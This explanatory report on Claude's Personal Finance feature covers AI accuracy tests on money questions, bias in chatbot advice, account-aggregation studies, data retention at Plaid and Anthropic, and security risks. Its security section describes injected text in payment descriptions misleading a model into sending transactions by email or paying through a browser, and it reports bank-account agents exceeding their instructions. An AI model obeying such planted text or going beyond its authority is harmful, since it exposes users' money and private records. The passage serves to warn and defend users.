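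The closest evidence comes from tests of general AI models on money questions, which measure whether the answers are right, and from studies of older apps that show people all their accounts together, which measure whether users end up better off. A correct answer doesn't guarantee better finances, since someone can read an accurate breakdown of last month's spending and change nothing, while even a simple app that only shows a balance can help its user avoid a fee.

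### OpenAI's test of its own feature

OpenAI did publish scores for its equivalent. It worked with more than 50 finance professionals to set the marking criteria and grade ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks, according to its *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model when the feature launched in May, scored 79 out of 100. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI offered on its more expensive Pro plan, scored 82.5. OpenAI has since released newer models.

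The score of 79 combines OpenAI's marks for accuracy and overall response quality, so it doesn't mean that 79% of the answers were correct. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the weights. If the two counted equally, 79 could come from 90 for accuracy and 68 for quality, or from 70 and 88, and someone relying on the figures in the answers would much prefer the first. The announcement also leaves out the number of tasks and how many of them involved totals from linked accounts. Still, the score gives users some useful information, and Anthropic could publish a similar one for Claude.

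### Outside tests of money questions

The largest outside test is *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) gives the detailed results. Which?, a British consumer organisation, ran a smaller test of free chatbots in 2026 and a broader one in November 2025. National Technology News' *Which? research finds AI tools giving ‘inaccurate and risky advice’* gives the scores from the November test. The Walter Bradley Center, an American research group, also ran a test in 2025, and VICE reported the results.

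| Test | Questions | AI tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn, September 2026 | 121 on debt, mortgages, pensions, tax and similar topics, each asked five times | 18, including free and paid versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot | 43% of answers passed on average; the best model passed 61% |
| Which?, 2026 | 15 common money questions, chosen from search trends | Free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, plus Google's AI Overviews | Overall scores of 60% to 68% |
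| Which?, November 2025 | 40 on money, law, health, travel and consumer rights | Six, not including Claude | 55% for Meta AI, 64% for ChatGPT, 68% for Copilot, 69% for Gemini |
| Walter Bradley Center, 2025 | 12 on finance | ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2 | Best score 5 out of 12, worst 1.5 |

Newer models have replaced all four that the Walter Bradley Center tested, so its scores are now mostly of historical interest. Even Saturn's test, the most recent, predates the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November.

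Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on did best in Saturn's test, where it scored 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older Anthropic model, was the worst of the free models and failed 82% of the time. Overall, paid models failed 49% of the time and free ones 63%. This is mildly encouraging for Personal Finance, which Anthropic sells only to paying subscribers, but the gap between the two Claude models shows that the brand name alone is a poor guide to performance.

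Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Suppose an answer needs five such points to pass and a model has a 90% chance of including each one, independently of the others. The model would include all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so it would fail about four answers in ten.

Omissions caused more than half of the failures. Incomplete answers made up 37.1% of them, and answers that left out a required figure, limit or deadline made up another 18.4%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and out-of-date ones for 2.3%. Since 57% of answers failed, roughly one answer in 30 failed because of an invented rule. These errors are less common than omissions but more worrying, because an invented rule sounds just like a real one, while a reader may notice that an answer is thin.

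The models did much worse on harder questions, passing 54% of the easiest, which needed no calculation, and 12% of the hardest, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Claude Opus 5 passed about a third of the hardest. Saturn's customers are the advisers whom consumers might otherwise consult, so it has a commercial interest in showing that consumers shouldn't rely on ordinary chatbots. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want other tests too.

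Which? marked more generously. Its researchers gave each answer a separate mark out of 20 for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, with 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, with 58%. The chatbots did best on questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as how to pay off debt. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

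Google fairly objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with web search switched on. Which? also complained that the chatbots tended to give American information unless the question mentioned the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini, for instance, used American standards to describe how far back travel insurers look into a customer's medical history. That tendency would be harmless for the Americans who can use Personal Finance.

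Models can score much higher on other tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes a personal finance section in which Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often got near-perfect scores on core topics, such as building a diversified portfolio. Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be better at personal finance than the newer Claude Opus 5, which passed 61% of Saturn's questions, so the difference probably comes from the questions and the marking. Income tax planning was difficult even in this test. The six closed models, which their makers keep on their own servers, scored between 40% and 100% on it, while the six open models, which anyone can download, scored between 10% and 30%.

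All these tests mostly measure whether a model knows financial rules and can apply them. That ability matters much more when a Claude user asks whether to pay off a student loan early than when they ask "Where did my money go this month?", which requires no knowledge of tax law.

### Tests that involve records

No public test seems to measure how well an assistant breaks down a household's spending from its bank feed, though a few come close in some respects.

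*MortarBench* (2026) has models answer questions from bank statements, as someone processing a mortgage application would. One of its prompts separates finding transactions from adding them up by asking for the relevant transactions, with amounts and dates, and telling the model not to calculate totals. In another method, the model lists every transaction that might be relevant with a confidence level for each, and an ordinary program drops those below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude more irrelevant payments but also more relevant ones. A spending assistant faces the same trade-off when deciding whether an unclear $600 transfer is rent.

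For a score on calculations over records, the nearest evidence is *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026). Its researchers gave three AI agents questions about several datasets, none of them household bank records, and let them use software tools to work out the answers. Each agent tried each question five times. The main measure, called pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If an agent made n attempts and got c of them right, then

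**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that got three of its five attempts right would have a pass@1 of 60% and a pass@5 of 100%.

The best agent, using GPT-5.5, had a pass@1 of 57%. No agent had a pass@5 above 70%, and none solved any question from the patents dataset. The questions were hard and newer models would probably do better, so 57% is not an estimate of Claude's accuracy on a grocery total. But the gap between pass@1 and pass@5 shows that an agent can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, which applies to Claude too. A user who asks only once can't tell which they got. Asking again in a new chat is a quick check. If the two totals differ, at least one is wrong, but matching totals may both contain the same mistake, such as counting a card payment as spending.

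*Bank-World* (2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts per model at each task. The models acted as bank staff and could send money, but one of their recurring failures also matters for Personal Finance. They sometimes calculated the correct total and then divided it wrongly among the recipients. A spending breakdown can go wrong in the same way, so a correct total is only weak evidence that the categories are right.

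Anthropic has published a finance score for Claude, but for work very different from managing personal finances. Its *Advancing Claude for Financial Services* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, came top of the Finance Agent benchmark with 55.3%. The benchmark consists of 537 expert-written questions about documents that companies file with the US securities regulator (Bigeard and Krishnan, 2025, *Finance Agent Benchmark*). It doesn't test household budgeting, though a model that can reconstruct a company's debts from its annual report may well be good at that too.

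### Is the advice sensible, and does it depend on who is asking?

Many questions about money have no single correct answer. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied such questions by working out what would happen to people who followed a model's advice for their whole lives.

The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts describing their finances and asking for advice on spending and investing, and kept the responses of 952. They then simulated people earning, saving and retiring under realistic conditions. At each age, they matched a simulated person with a prompt from a similar respondent, changed the financial details to fit, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the written advice into amounts to save and invest. The simulated person followed the advice, and the process repeated for the next year.

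The advice was broadly good. It would lead nearly everyone to have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, to invest mainly in diversified share funds, and to hold a smaller proportion in shares as they grew older. That is closer to what economists generally recommend than what the respondents were doing. GPT-5.2 is no longer current, but the researchers found similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the later GPT-5.6 Terra.

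The advice was also rather crude. The model often used round numbers and simple rules. Under its advice, people who had lost their jobs would have cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it, and retired people would have spent too little of their savings. Some of these problems were smaller when the prompt gave fuller financial details, mentioned planning over a lifetime and instructed the model to act in the user's interest.

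Linked accounts would supply some of those details automatically, so Claude might give better advice than a chatbot that has only what the user remembers to type. The study can't confirm this, because the better prompt changed several things at once. It also didn't cover insurance, housing or managing credit, though many people who open a budgeting tool are worried about their credit.

The researchers also found that simulated people who received advice on prompts written by men had about 5% more wealth at age 60 than those who received advice on prompts written by women, largely because the model recommended putting more into shares. To find out why, they took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man" at random. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The other third arose because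 the model recommended more in shares when the same prompt appeared to come from a man. Labels for race made practically no difference.

A University of Georgia study found that some chatbots gave different financial advice depending on a person's race and gender. Researchers gave seven chatbots three invented cases, changing only those two details, according to *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026). In one case, a 30-year-old earning $100,000, with two children and a spouse out of work, asked how much to keep for emergencies. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people. All seven chatbots recommended that a retired person withdraw 4% of their savings a year, regardless of race or gender.

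Claude recommended the same $37,500 emergency fund throughout, about $10,000 more than the average of the other chatbots. This is consistent, but not necessarily right for the family. That amount would cover six months of spending at $6,250 a month. If the family spent $4,500 a month, it would need $27,000 for six months. Linked accounts could help a lot here, because Claude could start from the family's real spending.

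The two studies are hard to compare. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so some of the differences in a study with three cases may be due to chance. Choukhmane and colleagues used a better method for isolating bias, adding labels at random to hundreds of real prompts, but they did most of their work on one model and asked about different decisions. Another audit, *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), found that models in India gave men more complex tax and estate planning advice, including on trusts, and gave women narrower suggestions for saving tax.

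Clothes shops, medical bills and donations to a church or mosque in two years of transactions can suggest a Personal Finance user's gender and religion, even if the user never states them. A researcher could test whether Claude's advice changes in response by giving it two sets of accounts with the same income and bills but different shops.

### What happened when people could see all their accounts

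The best field evidence on whether seeing accounts together helps people comes from a study in Iceland that did not involve chatbots. In *Mobile Apps and Financial Decision Making*, Carlin, Olafsson and Pagel (2023) studied users of Meniga, a service that shows a person's checking, savings and card accounts in one place. People could use it only in a web browser until November 2014, when the company released a phone app. Users then began checking their accounts much more often.

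The researchers looked mainly at non-sufficient funds (NSF) fees, which a bank charges when it refuses a payment because the customer doesn't have enough money. The customer gets nothing for the fee, so avoiding one is a clear gain. Ben-David, Mintz and Sade (2020) define an overdraft as a payment that takes the balance below zero, which American banks will often cover for a fee. Avoiding an overdraft fee is less clearly a gain, because the customer does get the purchase.

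Carlin and colleagues studied the records of 13,411 active users of a mobile banking app from November 2011 to January 2017, according to Rice Business' *Here’s One Way Mobile Banking Apps Can Save You Money*. They compared equal periods before and after the app's release and found that non-sufficient funds (NSF) fees per person fell by 14.1% over 12 months, 26.8% over 18 months and 38.4% over 24 months.

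The saving was small, between $4.46 and $4.79 per person per year at the 12-month point. Only 27.4% of users paid an NSF fee during the period, and if the whole saving went to them, each saved around $17 a year. The cheapest Claude plan with Personal Finance costs $200 a year, far more than that. But Icelandic fees were only about $8 or $9 each. At an assumed $35 a fee, a subscriber would need to avoid six a year to cover the $200. Very few people pay that many, and those who do may have better uses for the money.

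The study's one considerable strength is that Meniga chose the release date, so a sudden change after it is less likely to come from users all deciding to be more careful in the same month. But the main figures still come from comparing the same people before and after, and Iceland's economy was growing at the time. People with rising pay run out of money less often, with or without an app. This is a bigger problem for the 38.4% figure than for the 14.1% one, because it covers two years instead of one, leaving more time for other things to change.

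Carlin and colleagues found mixed results for overdraft interest and late fees. They didn't know each customer's interest rate, which makes changes in interest hard to interpret. Rice Business reports that both costs rose slightly and suggests that people were more willing to borrow in a growing economy. An earlier, more positive account of the Icelandic research, Columbia Business School's *How Finance Apps Can Boost Savings*, linked each additional login to about $1.77 less overdraft interest a month. The published version is more cautious and safer to rely on.

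A helpful tool could also raise some costs. Suppose a person has $500 in checking and sees that a $450 card payment is due. They pay it on time and avoid a late fee, but have only $50 left when an $80 phone bill arrives the next day. A study that counted only late fees would record a success, even though the person now has an overdraft. A fair measure of the benefit has to add up the fees on every account.

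The gains in Iceland were also uneven. People who had paid the most in fees before using the app saved the most, but women, people with high incomes and baby boomers also gained more than others. In the United States, people with lower incomes are more likely to live in households that pay these fees, according to Rice Business. A feature that costs at least $17 a month may reach few of them.

### Why the users of an app look better off than everyone else

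Companies often give much larger figures than these. In Meniga's *BBC talks to Georg Ludviksson on whether money apps work*, the company's co-founder says that people who start using finance apps spend 7% less on average over the next six to 12 months. Even if this is true, the apps may not have caused the drop.

People tend to install a budgeting app when they have already decided to do something about their spending, and some of them would have cut back without one. Many also start after an unusually expensive period. For example, someone who normally spends $3,000 a month might spend $4,200 in December and install an app on New Year's Day. If they go back to $3,000 in January, their spending will have fallen by 29%, even if the app had no effect.

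Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, because the two groups were different to begin with. Claude's users will be especially unusual because they pay for an AI subscription, live in the United States and are comfortable linking their bank accounts to a new product. If they have more savings than the average American next year, it will mostly be because they already had more before they used the feature.

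### How much carries over to Claude

Meniga's Icelandic app and Personal Finance both bring together accounts from different banks. The Icelandic app had no alerts or notifications, so its effect seems to have come simply from making the information easier to reach. Claude makes some of it even easier to reach, because someone can ask whether they can afford a $60 dinner instead of looking up three balances and a list of bills.

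But the people in the study could see their balance just by opening the app. Claude's users usually have to think of a question first, and people who are about to run out of money by accident are unlikely to be thinking about it. Claude's delayed balances are also a serious weakness for someone trying to avoid a refused payment the same afternoon. The bank's own free app is better for that purpose.

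An ordinary account app also interprets less. If it shows a balance of $212, the user has to decide what that means. Claude may say that the user can afford dinner, and it may be wrong. But it can also help with things that a list of accounts can't, such as working out which of two debts to pay first. The Icelandic study is therefore decent evidence for the part of Personal Finance that shows people their financial position, but almost no evidence for the part that gives them guidance.

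People seem to act on what AI tells them. InvestmentNews' *AI platforms are giving ultra-wealthy families flawed financial answers, study finds* cites a report in which 66% of people who used generative AI had asked it for financial advice, and 85% said they had acted on its recommendations. If that is roughly right, both good and bad answers will affect people's bank balances. The 85% figure gives only limited support to Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, in which everyone follows the advice every year for life, because acting on a recommendation once is much easier than saving for forty years.

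### What users say about it

Dammeir (2026), in *[New Report] How AI is shifting customer expectations for fintech products*, reports that in a survey, more than half of Americans had used AI to manage their finances in the previous 12 months, and 86% of those users said it helped them understand their finances better. Dammeir is head of payments at Plaid, which has a commercial interest in the result.

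These are opinions, and people can feel they understand their finances better after reading a confident answer that is wrong. In the same survey, 86% felt better informed, but only 53% said that AI had helped them manage their day-to-day spending. OpenAI's launch page quotes a psychologist who says ChatGPT helped with a realistic monthly plan for paying off a mortgage. That may well be true, but companies choose which customers to quote, and a plan doesn't show that the mortgage has been paid off.

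Anthropic is releasing Personal Finance gradually, so it is well placed to test whether the feature helps. It could choose at random which eligible subscribers get access first, then compare them with those still waiting. Both groups would need to agree to share their bank records with the researchers, who could then add up everyone's fees, card interest and savings over the following year. The comparison should include people who got access but never linked an account. Without them, the study would compare the keenest users with everyone else, which is the mistake behind most of the impressive figures for budgeting apps.

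## What happens to the financial data?

When a user links an account, the bank sends copies of up to two years of payments to Plaid, which passes them on to Anthropic. The two companies keep these copies for different purposes and lengths of time, and a user who wants them deleted has to deal with each company separately. Anthropic's promise not to train its models on conversations in the hub is clear and valuable, but it applies only to Anthropic.

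### What two years of transactions can reveal

A household that makes 100 payments a month shares about 2,400 records, or two years of payments, when it links its accounts. Most of these records reveal little on their own. A $15 payment at a pharmacy could be for shampoo, but $15 there every month for two years looks like a prescription. The patterns below are invented, as are the guesses a person or program might make from them.

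| Pattern in the records | Likely guess | How the guess could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacy every month and a heart clinic twice a year | The user has a heart condition | The user pays for a parent's treatment |
| A donation to the same mosque every week | The user is Muslim | The money goes to a food bank that the mosque runs |
| Coffee in one district on weekdays, groceries in another at weekends | Where the user works and lives | The user shops near a partner's home |
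| A family lawyer, then a second electricity bill | The user is getting divorced | The user is settling a relative's estate |

A model that can spot a forgotten gym membership can also spot payments to a fertility clinic without any special tool. There is no sign that Anthropic looks for such information, but the records contain it. Plaid does make some inferences itself, and its *End User Privacy Policy* (2025) gives location and annual income as examples.

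The records also include information about people who never agreed to share it. A joint account shows a partner's purchases, and a transfer labelled "bail money" can reveal that a friend needed bail.

### What the bank keeps

The bank has a record of the transactions whether or not the customer links the account to Claude. US banks generally have to keep many account records for at least five years, so a customer can't have the bank erase its record of last month's payments, even by unlinking Claude.

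Through two Plaid services, though, a bank could learn that a customer has linked a card to an AI assistant. Permissions Manager shows a bank the connections its customers have made, partly so that the bank can let them turn those connections off. Bank Intelligence gives banks insights drawn from those connections, for purposes that include designing products and retaining customers. The customer's questions to the assistant go to Anthropic.

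### What Plaid keeps, and why

Plaid may hold much more data than Claude receives. Depending on the product and the bank, it may collect the full account number, the owner's name, address and date of birth, and the location and IP address of the device used to link the account.

Plaid uses the data to run its service, prevent fraud and improve its products. It also reserves the right to use the data "to develop, train, test, and deploy artificial intelligence", so a grocery payment that Anthropic won't train on could still help train one of Plaid's models. Plaid says it trained its transaction-labelling model on de-identified data, which leaves out details that identify a person.

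Plaid also has a version of the policy with the same effective date, 8 December 2025, that doesn't mention AI. It refers only to developing new products and services, which is broad enough to include AI. A cautious user would assume that the more explicit wording applies.

Plaid says it doesn't share personal data for its own marketing, and that it lets outside companies use the data for their marketing only if the user consents. It may hand over data in response to a subpoena, and it may pass data to a new owner if another company buys Plaid.

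There is no fixed time limit. Plaid keeps data for as long as it considers the data necessary, and says its systems should delete a user's personal data automatically when an app removes the connection. It may still keep data in six situations:

- the user has another app connected through Plaid
- Plaid needs the data for one of its own services that the user requested
- the law requires Plaid to keep it
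- Plaid needs it to prevent fraud, protect privacy, provide support or investigate misuse
- Plaid has aggregated or anonymised it so that nobody can reasonably identify the user
- the user has agreed to let Plaid keep it longer

The exception for other apps probably affects the most people. In Plaid's own survey, the average person used three to four financial apps (Plaid, 2026). Someone who unlinks Claude but still has a payment app connected through Plaid may leave a copy of their data with Plaid. Plaid's policy is unclear about whether it would then keep all the data or only what the payment app needs.

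Users anywhere can ask Plaid to correct or delete their data or send them a copy, though legal exemptions may limit what Plaid does. It makes sense to ask for the copy first, because that's the best way to find out what data Plaid has.

### The 2022 privacy settlement

Between May and July 2020, consumers filed five lawsuits against Plaid, which were combined into one case, according to a document from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They accused Plaid of using their banking logins to harvest and sell detailed financial data without their consent (Bloomberg Law, *Plaid to Pay $58 Million to Settle Data Privacy Class Action*, 2022). In April 2021 the judge dismissed some of the claims, including one under the federal anti-hacking law, but let state privacy claims go ahead.

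The two sides then settled for $58 million. The judge gave final approval on 20 July 2022, according to *Final Approval Granted to $58 Million Settlement in Plaid Consumer Privacy Lawsuit* (2022), an announcement by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the consumers. Vixio's *US Judge Approves Plaid Privacy Suit Settlement* (2022) reports that the settlement covered around 98 million Plaid users. If all of them had claimed, each share would have been about 59 cents before legal fees.

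Vixio also goes too far in writing that the money was for people "whose data was sold without consent". The case ended without a trial, so no court decided whether Plaid had done this. Orrick's *Court grants final approval of privacy class action settlement* (2022) notes that the judge called one of the consumers' arguments, based on California's anti-phishing law, "relatively untested".

The changes to Plaid's practices matter more to a Claude user than the money. Proskauer's *Settlement in Plaid Fintech Data Case* sets out the terms as the two sides proposed them in August 2021:

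- Plaid would delete transaction histories it had collected from people whose apps had never asked for them.
- It would store only the types of data that an app requested or that Plaid needed to provide its services, unless the user agreed to more.
- It would explain its role when people linked an account, and make them actively agree to its privacy policy.
- It would stop using a bank's own colours on the screen where people typed their bank password.
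- It would tell people how to manage connections and delete data through Plaid Portal, its consumer dashboard.

Deleting old histories doesn't help Personal Finance users, because Claude does request transactions. The storage limit could help them, since Plaid would have little reason to store investment holdings for Claude if Anthropic doesn't request them.

But Plaid's promises about future conduct covered a minimum of three years. If that period began at the final approval, it ended in July 2025, more than a year before Anthropic launched the feature. Plaid still runs the Portal and tells people which data an app requests, so at least some of the changes have lasted, but it may no longer be required to keep them.

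### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic doesn't train models on conversations in the hub. The user's privacy settings apply to anything they share with Claude elsewhere. People on the consumer plans have been able to choose whether to allow training on their data since August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), and can change their choice at any time. Anthropic says data from people who allow training helps improve Claude's reasoning and its detection of scams and abuse.

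Excluding a chat from training doesn't mean deleting it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives these general periods for its consumer products:

| Material | How long Anthropic may keep it |
|---|---|
| A chat the user deletes | It leaves the chat history at once and Anthropic's storage within 30 days |
| A chat the user allows Anthropic to train on | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| A chat that automated systems flag as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the safety scores attached to it |
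| Feedback, such as a thumbs-down | 5 years |

Anthropic may also keep chats for longer when the law requires it or to resolve a dispute. These are general rules that don't mention Personal Finance, though the retention period for training data shouldn't matter for hub chats. Users can easily trigger the feedback rule without meaning to. If someone clicks thumbs-down because Claude got the grocery total wrong, Anthropic may keep the data attached to that complaint for five years.

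The table covers chats, not the balances and transactions that Claude receives through Plaid. Anthropic's announcement refers users to a Help Center article, *Use Personal Finance in Claude*, for how it uses and keeps that financial data. The 30-day rule for deleted chats doesn't necessarily apply to synced bank data, so the article is worth reading before linking an account to check exactly how long Anthropic keeps it.

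People at Anthropic may be able to read some chats. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* confirms that the company keeps consumers' prompts and Claude's replies for safety purposes. Its general retention page doesn't specify which employees can open a flagged chat, so it is safest to assume that a person might read one. A question about rent is unlikely to trigger a flag.

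### What Claude remembers

Claude's memory is a set of notes about the user that it carries from one chat to the next. Memory is on by default for individual subscribers. Claude can also search a paying user's past chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, both features are designed to leave out any chat in which Claude has used the linked accounts.

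Anthropic doesn't train on chats that take place in the hub, but Claude may still remember details from them if it hasn't used the linked accounts. For example, if a user opens the hub, mentions a $9,000 card debt and asks only what an APR is, the chat might leave a note in memory.

Timing could also matter, because Claude saves notes during a chat. If a user begins with "I've just lost my job" and Claude opens the accounts two messages later, the job loss may already be in memory. Anthropic's description doesn't make clear whether this happens, but a user can check the list of saved topics in Claude's settings.

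### A question in the hub and a statement pasted elsewhere

Suppose a subscriber opens the hub and asks how much they spent on medical care in November. Claude reads the linked accounts and finds $640, most of it paid to one clinic. Plaid still has the payment records after the chat, but Anthropic won't train on the exchange, and Claude shouldn't bring up the clinic next week in a chat about holiday plans.

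If the same person downloads November's bank statement, pastes it into an ordinary chat and asks the same question, quite different rules apply to the data, even though the answer may be identical. Ehsan warned readers about this difference the day after the launch.

If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of the chat for up to five years. If the user later changes their mind, Anthropic will leave the chat out of future training, but it won't remove the chat from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress.

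Claude may also save details from the statement to memory. By default it leaves out sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, and it never saves a financial account number, even if asked. Anthropic doesn't list debts or savings goals among the exclusions, so Claude could well remember that the user owes $8,000 on a card.

An incognito chat avoids most of this. The table compares the options.

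| | Question about linked accounts in the hub | Statement in an ordinary chat | Statement in an incognito chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic train on it? | No | Only if the user's settings allow it | No |
| Can Claude save it to memory? | No | Yes, unless the user turns memory off | No |
| Can Claude search it later? | No | Yes, unless the user turns search off | No |
| Does Plaid receive the data? | Yes | No | No |
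| How much does Claude get? | Up to two years, plus new transactions | Whatever the user pastes | Whatever the user pastes |

For a question about a single month, pasting a statement into an incognito chat arguably exposes less data than linking an account. Plaid gets nothing, Anthropic gets one month instead of 24, and the user can remove their name, address and account number first. It takes more work, though, and becomes tedious for anyone who wants an answer every week. Turning off memory for one chat is a weaker precaution, because Claude can still find that chat in later searches and the user's training setting still applies.

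If a user copies information from the hub into an ordinary chat, such as Claude's list of medical payments to draft a letter to an insurer, the rules for ordinary chats apply to the copy.

### Unlinking, revoking access and deleting chats

A user who wants to stop using the feature can unlink the bank in Claude, disconnect it through Plaid Portal, or delete their conversations, but no single step has the effect of all three.

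| Action | What it does | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinking the bank in Claude | Claude can no longer see the account's data | Past conversations, and Plaid's copy if an exception applies |
| Disconnecting in Plaid Portal | Plaid stops supplying Claude with data from the account | Past conversations, data Anthropic already has, and possibly Plaid's copy |
| Deleting a conversation | Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days | The link, which keeps supplying new transactions, and Plaid's copy |

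It is easy to forget that past conversations can contain financial data too. If Claude wrote in November that the user had paid a clinic $640, that sentence stays in the chat after the user unlinks the bank. Of the three steps, only deleting the chat removes it.

Anthropic's promise about unlinking an account does not include deleting the data. OpenAI says it removes synced account data within 30 days of disconnection, according to Tom's Guide's *What sane individual feels comfortable giving this level of access to OpenAI*.

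At Plaid, disconnecting and deleting may also be separate steps. Plaid says in its privacy policy that people can use the Portal for both, but in its March 2026 guide it describes the Portal as the place to disconnect an account and sends people who want their data deleted to a separate form. Using the form as well takes a few minutes and removes the doubt. It makes sense to disconnect first, since an active connection is one of Plaid's reasons for keeping data. A full deletion might interrupt other apps that a person uses through Plaid.

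Users need to check Claude's memory separately, because deleting an ordinary chat doesn't delete the notes Claude saved from it. They have to delete those notes one by one or reset the whole memory. If someone pasted in a statement and deleted the chat the same day, Claude may still have a note about their debts months later.

Deleting the Claude app from a phone does none of this. *What to consider when sharing your financial data*, an archived guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, warns that data sharing continues after someone deletes an app, and that even changing the bank password may not stop it. The guide advises people to cancel the authorisation and ask the service to delete the data it has collected.

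Deleting the whole Claude account is more drastic and can be slow. Anthropic's *Deleting Claude accounts* tells paying subscribers to cancel and wait for the current subscription period to end before deleting the account, so someone who paid for a year of Pro in November 2026 could have to wait until November 2027. They can unlink their banks and delete their chats in the meantime.

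## What are the security risks, and who bears a loss?

A thief who gets into someone's Claude account can read up to two years of their payments, but can't use Personal Finance to send money because its access is read-only. To take money, the thief would also need, for example, the bank password or a victim willing to make the payment, and the stolen records can help them get either.

Who bears the loss depends mostly on how the money left the account. Federal law protects bank customers well when a stranger makes a transfer, but much less when they make the payment themselves or have given someone their login. In autumn 2026, several large US banks told customers they would be responsible for what an AI agent did with their login.

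### How criminals could get the data and use it

Once a user links a bank to Claude, anyone with the user's Claude login can see transactions that they would otherwise generally have to get past the bank's security to see. They can also ask Claude when the user gets paid and which companies send the bills, instead of reading through the transactions. If the user signs in to Claude through an email or Google account, anyone who controls that account can probably get into Claude too.

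Criminals could also break into a company that holds the data, and the longer the company keeps data, the more they would find. A leak at Anthropic could expose payments, balances and the last four digits of account numbers. A leak at Plaid could be worse, since Plaid may hold full account numbers, names and addresses, as well as the passwords of customers whose banks still use the older connection method. A stolen access token is less useful because it doesn't work on its own.

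Banks disclaim responsibility for such leaks. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, the company that receives the data is solely responsible for keeping it secure. Bank of America's *Full Terms* for sharing data through Plaid disclaims responsibility for how the recipient uses or discloses the data. A customer whose records of medical payments leaked from Plaid or Anthropic would therefore have to seek compensation from that company.

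Chase also tries to recover its own costs. The *Terms of use* for JPMorgan Chase's website require anyone who uses the bank's systems to access accounts they don't own to cover the bank's losses from a data breach, including the cost of notifying customers and monitoring their credit. Plaid may have negotiated different terms.

A fake linking page is a more direct way for a criminal to reach the money. Genuine linking also involves signing in to the bank, so a request for the bank login wouldn't seem strange. A criminal could email a user to say that their link has expired and include a button that opens a copy of the bank's sign-in page. If the user enters their password and one-time code, the criminal can use both on the real site. Many of the first users will have genuine links to renew in November 2027, which would be a good time for a criminal to send such emails.

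Criminals can also use transaction data to make a lie more convincing. Suppose a caller claims to work for the bank's fraud team and knows the last four digits of the user's card and that the user paid a dentist $412 on Tuesday. Both details could have come from Personal Finance, but many people would take them as proof that the call was genuine. The caller then asks the user to move their savings to a "safe" account, and the user makes the transfer.

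### What changes when Claude has other tools

Claude also reads text that the user didn't write, such as payment descriptions. Outsiders can influence that text, and their wording can sometimes mislead an AI model. If Claude can only read bank data and reply, the likely result is a bad answer. Claude might overlook a suspicious charge or recommend a fraudulent website, and the user could still lose money by acting on that answer.

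The possible harm grows if the model has other tools in the same conversation. A misled model with access to email could send the user's transactions to someone else. One that controls a web browser could make a payment if the user is signed in to their bank there, because the read-only limit applies only to the Plaid link.

Permissions can vary a lot even within one financial service. According to Era's *Connect any AI agent to your bank accounts*, assistants on its paid plans can change spending categories and set rules. Era is also letting a small group of users test transfers between their own accounts. Transfers are off by default, and the user must approve each one. Moving rent money into savings on the wrong day could cause an overdraft, even though such a transfer wouldn't send money to a thief.

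Some assistants connect to Era with a key that the user creates. By default, Era ticks some permissions that allow changes, so a user who wants read-only access has to untick them. Era also shares its memory between all the assistants a user connects. If one assistant saved a false note about the user's finances, the others could rely on it.

### What the banks told their customers

An AI agent is a program that can answer questions and also carry out tasks for someone, such as paying a bill. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* described an Axios investigation that found agents operating in customers' accounts at major US banks without the banks' approval. In many cases, customers had given the agent their username and password. Keverenge (2026), in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*, adds that agents sometimes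 went beyond their instructions and that banks struggle to tell whether an agent is authorized.

Bank of America told customers by email that month never to share their login with another person or outside service, including an AI tool. If they did, the bank wrote, "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access". Сизов (2026), in *Bank of America*, adds that the bank could mistake the assistant for a thief and lock the customer out.

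The email doesn't cover linking an account to Claude the normal way. Bank of America's *Third Party App/Service Data Sharing* recommends that customers sign in at the bank and approve the sharing there, which also lets them see which data a service receives.

Wells Fargo's terms are broader. The bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises changes that took effect on 24 November. When a customer uses an outside AI tool to access their accounts, the tool's requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank can also restrict or block particular tools.

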